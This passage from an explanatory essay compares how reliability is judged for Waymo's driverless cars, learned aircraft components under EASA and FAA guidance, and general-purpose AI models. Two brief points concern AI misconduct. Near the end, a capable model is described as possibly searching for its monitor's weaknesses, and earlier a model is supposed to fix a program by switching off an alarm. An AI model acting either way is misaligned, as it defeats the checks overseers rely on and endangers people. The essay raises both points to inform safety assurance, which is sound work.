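Waymo (2026) argues that its performance stayed robust when it added airports and Atlanta, a city with its own road layouts and traffic patterns. The Atlanta results support this for injuries. In 5.4 million miles, the cars had about five injury crashes, compared with 35 expected from human drivers. This is good evidence that the system can transfer from one warm American city to another. The current data include no significant snowfall for either Waymo or human drivers, so they provide hardly any evidence about Denver, where it snows regularly.

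Pooling miles from different areas can hide a high crash rate in a new one. If 5% of the miles were in conditions with ten times the usual rate of serious crashes, the overall rate would rise by only 45%. With about three serious crashes in the whole record, nobody could distinguish that increase from chance. Separate figures for each area would avoid the pooling, but they would be most useful early in a new area's operation, when there are few miles to base them on.

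In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo excluded Atlanta and Mountain View from both the city comparisons and the pooled total because they had too few miles. The excluded crashes had caused only property damage. It makes sense not to publish a percentage for a city with very few miles, but there is less reason to remove those miles from the total, since they come from the least familiar streets.

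### Crashes that nobody reports

Driverless car companies must report even minor contact, but the US road safety agency estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Comparing all of Waymo's reported contacts with police records of human drivers' crashes would therefore make its cars look far worse than they are.

Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. This correction is uncertain because the estimate is national and reporting may differ between cities, but it doesn't change the result much. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 73%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

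The count of serious crashes may be incomplete for the most recent months. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. If three unresolved cases turned out to be serious, the count would double from three to six, but the reduction in serious crashes would still be about 90%.

Airlines have less reason for such doubts about engine shutdowns, because EASA counts them whatever the cause, including shutdowns the crew chose as a precaution. The main exception is a shutdown followed immediately by an automatic restart, which airlines must report separately.

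### Near misses

When accidents are too rare to count, analysts can count something more frequent, such as hard braking or narrow escapes. ETOPS uses single-engine shutdowns, which a formula connects to the loss of both engines. Most near misses have no such formula, so analysts have to assume a fixed ratio between them and accidents.

Waymo's figures are a reason for caution about estimating serious crashes from the number of injury crashes. Human drivers have about 17 injury crashes for every serious one. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 156 injury crashes would predict about nine serious crashes, three times the actual number. Automated cars apparently have a different mix of crashes, so the human ratio doesn't apply to them. Here the ratio overestimated serious crashes, but it would underestimate them for a system that avoided small bumps and occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while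 driving at full speed.

The ratio can also change once developers use near misses as a target. If they tune a car to brake hard less often, it will have fewer recorded near misses, but it may hit more people.

Near misses are more useful as warnings. In their final report of 2002, the French investigators of the Concorde crash counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres. In six of them, the damage included a hole in a fuel tank. Nobody could have estimated the probability of a fatal fire from those six cases, but they showed how one could start in an aircraft that then had a fatal accident rate of zero.

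### Proven in use

In a "proven in use" argument, a manufacturer offers a program's years of service in other products as evidence that it will be reliable in a new system. IEC 61508's annex on statistical evidence recommends such arguments particularly for operating systems.

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers this close to infeasible. In his example, a company has logs of 100 million hours without a failure and wants to support a limit of one failure in 10 million hours. The simple rule asks for only 46 million hours at 99% confidence, so the record looks more than sufficient. But the rule's conditions are the same for service records as for tests, and Ladkin thinks an operating system is unlikely to meet them:

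- **The inputs must follow the same distribution as before.** Some programs have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode they no longer do their normal job. If the old users never entered the combination and the new system produces it once in 10,000 demands, the program will fail about once in 10,000 demands, however long its clean record.
- **The failures must not depend on the program's history.** An operating system that has just started is very unlikely to fail in the next few microseconds. One that is already in the middle of a sequence leading to a crash is certain to.
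- **Someone must have noticed every failure.** This includes any that another failure hid.
- **No unknown factor may affect the result.** In one assessment, the developers had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

One way to avoid the problem of history is to treat each run, from start-up to shutdown, as a single trial. Ladkin replies that each trial then has a long sequence of inputs that has probably never occurred before, and that the same sequences would have to occur again in future. This demand seems too strict. The sign detector never receives exactly the same image twice, yet testers can estimate its error rate as long as the old and new images come from the same distribution. But Ladkin is right that a company would struggle to show that the distribution is the same for an operating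 system in a new product. Treating each run as one trial also leaves less evidence, since 100 million hours would be only 100,000 trials if runs averaged 1,000 hours.

He accepts the method for simpler functions. A reactor protection system, for instance, can start from the same state at each demand, read a short series of measurements and then reset. Its demands are independent in the necessary sense, so a record without failures can support a claim about the next demand if the inputs are also comparable.

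In an earlier opinion piece, *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) went further and argued that engineers should stop claiming extremely low failure rates for software. He pointed out that even very good developers delivered programs with a known fault for every few thousand lines of code, and that one of the best results he knew of was a fault for every 25,000 lines. A small program may still be free of faults, but these figures make it unreasonable to assume so merely because nobody has reported a failure.

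Waymo's comparison avoids some of these objections because it covers the same service in the same cities, and the crash rate is high enough to measure. A supplier that sold the car's pedestrian detector to another manufacturer would face all of them. If the new car's camera were mounted half a metre higher, every image would differ from those in the record. The old system may also have caught many of the detector's errors with other sensors before they caused a crash. Without a log of those errors, the supplier could infer little from 270 million miles of driving about how often the detector fails.

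## What authorities accept as grounds for approval

An authority has to decide on a new system before the system has a service record. EASA has published the most detailed account of what it would accept for learned components in aircraft, though most of it is still guidance or a proposal. The clearest rule in that account limits how serious the effects of a component's failure may be.

### How critical a learned component may be

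Under Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA will initially accept a learned component only if nothing inside it needs development assurance level A or B. The limit is lower for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data.

| Failure condition | Level normally needed | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | No | No |
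| Hazardous | B | No | No |
| Major | C | Yes | No |
| Minor | D | Yes | Yes |

The sign detector is eligible because it learns from labelled images and losing its warning is a minor failure condition. It would still be eligible if pilots came to depend on it and the authority reclassified the failure as major. A network that had to keep an airliner on the runway in thick fog would not be eligible.

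EASA's reasons are practical. It has little operating experience with its own guidance, and there are no agreed methods yet for meeting the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It adds that generalisation bounds are even less mature for unsupervised learning.

The cap also falls close to the point where direct testing becomes impractical, although EASA doesn't give this as a reason. A major failure condition is allowed to occur about 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred units running continuously would complete in about four months. Supporting the figure for a hazardous condition, 10⁻⁷, would take the same units 34 years.

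EASA also forbids reducing the level inside a learned component. In conventional systems, the industry's guidelines sometimes let a designer replace one level B item with two independent level C items, since both would have to fail. Under EASA's rule, two networks developed to level C can't together serve as a level B component. The rule is sensible because separately trained networks tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

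The wording applies to items inside the component, so it seems to allow a designer to give a hazardous function to a conventional level B channel and place a less critical network beside it. The argument for approval would then depend mainly on the conventional channel and its independence from the network.

Below the cap, EASA asks for "learning assurance". The developer has to show that the training and test data are correct and represent the ODD, and that the model performs at a specified level on new inputs and under disturbance. The nine-step method then relates that performance to the safety objectives. If a developer can't fully meet the objectives on learning or on explaining the model's outputs, it can add a monitor with a conventional backup, or let the crew switch the function off. These measures can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

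The guidance is not binding, and following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can apply it to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that records how the applicant and the agency will settle an open issue. EASA says it will revisit the limits once it has more experience.

### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first proposal for formal AI requirements, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work together with them.

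Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA on two limits in the proposal:

- **Criticality.** EASA would initially limit how critical an AI system may be.
- **Learning in service.** A safety-related system may not continue to learn while it operates. The developer has to retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

The ban on learning in service ensures that the network in use is the one that was tested, since a changed network needs new tests. It also means the sign detector can't adapt to a new style of sign until its developer has collected images, retrained the network and shown that the new version is acceptable.

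The proposal isn't yet law. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March, and that on 10 September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. EASA plans a second proposal to connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that this would follow in 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step. Until EASA publishes it, a manufacturer can't know exactly how the general requirements will enter the rules for airliner equipment.

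The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter conditions. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people can't understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions. Read literally, this would exclude the sign detector, because nobody can meaningfully trace its answer through the network.

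EASA asks for less. It wants engineers and accident investigators to get technical detail about the model, and crews to get only the information they need to use its output in time. This is more realistic, but an explanation that helps a pilot may reveal little about whether the network will fail on the next image. The association also says an AI system should meet the same standards as any other equipment. EASA can apply the same limits on failure conditions, but it can't demand that every number in a network trace back to a written requirement.

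### Advanced automation and credit for safety benefits

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published in June 2026, adds systems that make and carry out decisions with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present. EASA calls these systems Level 3. The levels measure how much authority people hand over and are separate from the assurance levels. A Level 1 system only assists a person, but its failure could still be major.

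*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the document's opening chapters, describes two ways of supervising a Level 3 system. A person can step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent system can supervise it. Like any run-time monitor, both can miss errors. If the system makes a confident error, it may never alert the remote person, and an independent system must be able to recognise the failures it was installed to catch.

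The essay also describes a proposed credit for "net safety benefit". Safety assessments normally consider what happens when equipment fails and ignore the accidents it prevents. EASA would allow the required assurance level to drop by one if an AI system demonstrably made operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case.

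Suppose crews without a warning system pass "No Entry" signs ten times in a million flights. If the sign detector prevented eight of those errors and its false alarms caused one new one, the total would fall to three. Refusing the detector because its development fell slightly short of the normal level would therefore allow seven more errors per million flights.

The figure of eight prevented errors is a claim about reliability, so less rigorous development would weaken the evidence for the benefit that justified the lower rigour. An authority could avoid this circularity by requiring independent evidence of the benefit before it allows a reduction in rigour.

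"Shadow operations", which the essay also mentions, could supply some of the evidence by running the system on real flights to collect data. The sign detector might record its answers without showing them to the crew. If 50 aircraft each made five flights a day and passed two signs per flight, they would pass 15,000 signs in 30 days. If the detector missed none, that would be enough to support a limit of one missed sign in 5,000. But because the pilots wouldn't see the warnings, the data couldn't show whether having them would make pilots look outside less.

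EASA describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Comments closed in August, and the agency still called it a proposed issue in EASA (2026), a summary for a September conference of Asian and Pacific authorities.

### The FAA and the joint standard

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA says it plans to work within existing aviation rules, start with lower-risk uses and extend its approach as it gains experience. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which change in service. Developers can assess a learned system before release, much like a new version of software, whereas a learning system needs assessment throughout its operation.

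The roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's cap and no detailed method of compliance, so an American manufacturer would have to agree on much of the evidence with the FAA for each project. If the existing rules don't adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA can write special conditions for that design. Rule 25.1309 still applies, including its ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe.

Both agencies expect an industry standard to help. A joint group of SAE and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, is writing it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reported in June that the standard was still in development, with a target of December 2026. The standard would give manufacturers a common list of activities and records, as DO-178C does for conventional software, but only once each authority recognises it as a way to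 comply.

The same paper argues that DO-178C doesn't suit neural networks because the standard assumes that identical inputs give identical outputs. But a network that no longer learns meets that assumption. The paper's stronger argument is that requirements can't be traced to the network's parameters.

The paper also objects that neither the draft standard nor EASA's proposal gives a test for whether the documents governing an AI system are complete. Such a test might find a missing instruction or responsibility, but it couldn't show that the ODD includes every kind of glare or dirt that matters.

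### The missing precedent

In October 2024, EASA expected to grant its first AI approval soon. Its AI programme manager said the framework made it possible in 2025 to certify a system that assists a human operator (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*).

No public example yet shows EASA certifying an airborne AI function. EASA's September 2026 summary describes AI for assisting aircrew as something the industry is exploring, and it lists guidance, research and proposed rules among recent work, but no certified airborne function. The summary could have left out an approval, but applicants still have no published case that shows what evidence EASA found sufficient for a given severity class.

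Systems that help a pilot look for something are the most likely early candidates. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists visual detection of other aircraft, visual landing and detection of runway incursions among the uses under study. When a network is used to detect other aircraft, a pilot who is still looking outside may see one that it misses. That can keep the failure condition minor or major, within the cap.

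Approval of more independent systems appears to be much further away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve systems that share decisions with people or act under human supervision before 2035. He gave 2050 for systems that people can't override.

### Numbers and human drivers on the road

Authorities have moved faster with cars, which can often stop when something goes wrong. They have also set their criteria differently.

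In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles made in small series. It gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on EU accidents involving cars, lorries, buses and coaches. The regulation is legally binding, but this number is not a mandatory limit. The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, and it may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

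Showing a rate of no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 95% confidence takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years. Waymo's driverless record up to June 2026 is about 18 million hours, assuming an average speed of 15 mph. A manufacturer therefore can't demonstrate this rate on the road before approval, so the authority has to rely on other evidence. The regulation accordingly calls for an assessment of the safety concept, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, checks on any simulator used, and in-service reports.

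Counting deaths per hour also favours slow vehicles. The American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles equals 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 30 mph and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ at 15 mph. A city taxi could therefore move closer to the criterion by spending more time in slow traffic.

**The United Nations.** UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply, covers automated lane keeping. It requires the system not to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and for some situations it defines "preventable" exactly. If another car cuts in front at a lower speed, the original version requires the system to avoid a collision whenever

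$$\text{time to collision} > \frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where *v* is the difference in speed. The time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by *v*. Braking at 6 metres per second squared until the speeds match uses up a gap of *v*²/(2 × 6), and dividing that by *v* gives the first term. The second term allows for a delay before the brakes take effect. If the car behind is 10 metres per second faster, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of nearly 12 metres. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

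Testers can check this rule on a track in a day. It sets a clear minimum for one kind of event, but it doesn't limit how often the system may fail over its whole domain. A system could pass every prescribed cut-in test and still misread debris.

By early 2026, UN negotiators had also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in service.

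In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves an automated driving system before use. States can require permits. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, without setting a numerical threshold, and nobody has a reliable crash rate for such drivers.

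### A number or a reasoned case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Authorities have long used such cases for railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) traces much of the current work on trustworthy autonomous systems to this tradition and mentions ISO PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in cars. A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For the sign detector, it might include these:

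| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses at most one sign in 5,000 | 15,000 recorded encounters without a miss | The recordings may leave out rare weather |
| Crews use it only in its approved domain | Procedures, and checks on each image | A crew may not recognise low sun on a wet surface |
| A missed sign is only a minor failure | Simulator trials in which pilots keep looking out | Pilots may rely on the warning after months of use |
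| The aircraft carries the version that testers examined | Version records and tests on the aircraft's computer | Someone may install an update without repeating the tests |

Only the first claim contains a failure probability, yet an error in any of the others could make the approval unsafe. This is the best argument for a reasoned case. The 737 MAX accidents came from wrong assumptions about pilots and sensors, and a stricter failure rate for the software would not have corrected those assumptions. A case also lets the authority ask why a particular test represents real use, which it cannot do when given only a number.

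The argument for a numerical threshold is that a persuasive document can justify almost anything. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft's long service record meant it was already safe. They treated the exercise as paperwork to confirm that belief.

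If an authority sets a failure limit of one in 5,000 in advance, it can reject an applicant whose evidence supports a failure rate of only one in 1,000, however good the applicant's explanation. The same limit also applies to competing manufacturers. Levy and Perl propose publishing the limit first for much the same reason.

A reliability threshold is useful only if the evidence can distinguish a system that meets it from one that doesn't. If the limit is 10⁻⁹ and tests can support only 10⁻⁵, engineers have to make up the remaining factor of 10,000 with assumptions about architecture and independence. Two manufacturers could report the same number from very different assumptions, so the authority still has to examine their reasoning.

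A combination seems better than either alone. The authority would fix a tolerable risk before seeing the results, and the applicant would state which part of its claim comes from measurement and which from judgement. People who had no part in writing the case should look for reasons to reject it. The weak point is the authority's expertise, because the authority has to recognise a bad assumption that may be somewhere in thousands of pages.

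*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes assurance cases that incorporate new evidence throughout a system's life. An authority could then start with a narrow approval and widen it as service data arrive, much as it does with ETOPS. The authority would also have to withdraw approval when new evidence contradicts the case, which is harder once airlines or passengers depend on the system.

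### Models without a bounded domain

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, accept almost any request, so nobody can list the conditions in which people will use them or predict how often each will occur. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's proposed Issue 03 treats artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do almost any task, as impossible to certify at present. The proposal does allow language models, including ready-made ones, under strict limits on criticality.

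An aircraft function can have a narrow operational domain even if the model inside it doesn't. For example, a developer might use a language model only to suggest radio frequencies from an approved list, with conventional software rejecting anything else. The authority would then assess that function, including the check on the model's output.

EASA makes a similar distinction for AI tools that engineers or airlines use on the ground. If people or other programs fully and independently check a tool's output, the tool may need no formal qualification. Safety then depends more on the quality of the check than on the quality of the model. If someone relies on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

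*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* argues that classical safety engineering has trouble with these models because it expects a yes-or-no answer, while they draw their outputs at random from a distribution. Randomness alone isn't the main obstacle. Aircraft engineers already set probabilities for random hardware failures, and Pai's sum needs only a small change:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \Pr(x)\,r(x)$$

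Here *r*(*x*), the chance that the model gives a dangerous response to input *x*, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Testers can estimate it by running the same input many times, but they can't estimate the whole sum if *X* has no boundary and Pr(*x*) changes whenever users find a new purpose for the model.

Published measures of a model's ability don't provide a hazard rate, which is the number of dangerous events per hour of use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports the length of task that a model completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is useful for tracking what models can do, but it doesn't measure how often dangerous events occur, because most failed tasks aren't dangerous.

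Suppose a model attempts one task an hour and fails at 20% of them. If one failure in 10,000 injures someone, failures cause 2 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour. If one failure in 100 does, they cause 2 × 10⁻³, a hundred times as many, although the model's success rate is the same. A successful task can also be dangerous, for instance if the model fixes a program by switching off an alarm. Test tasks are not a sample of real use, so even the 20% may not apply outside the test.

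Some researchers have therefore looked for safety cases that don't need an operational profile. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe several kinds of argument a developer could make about catastrophic harm. One is that the model can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. If so, it doesn't matter how often each request occurs. The developer has to show that its testers drew out the model's full abilities, and the argument fails once a newer model can do what the old one couldn't.

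The developer would then have to argue that its controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one, or that the model would behave safely despite being capable of causing harm. The argument from controls resembles the case for a run-time monitor, but it is harder to make because a capable model, unlike glare that interferes with a sign detector, might search for its monitor's weaknesses. Failure rates from ordinary operation could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.
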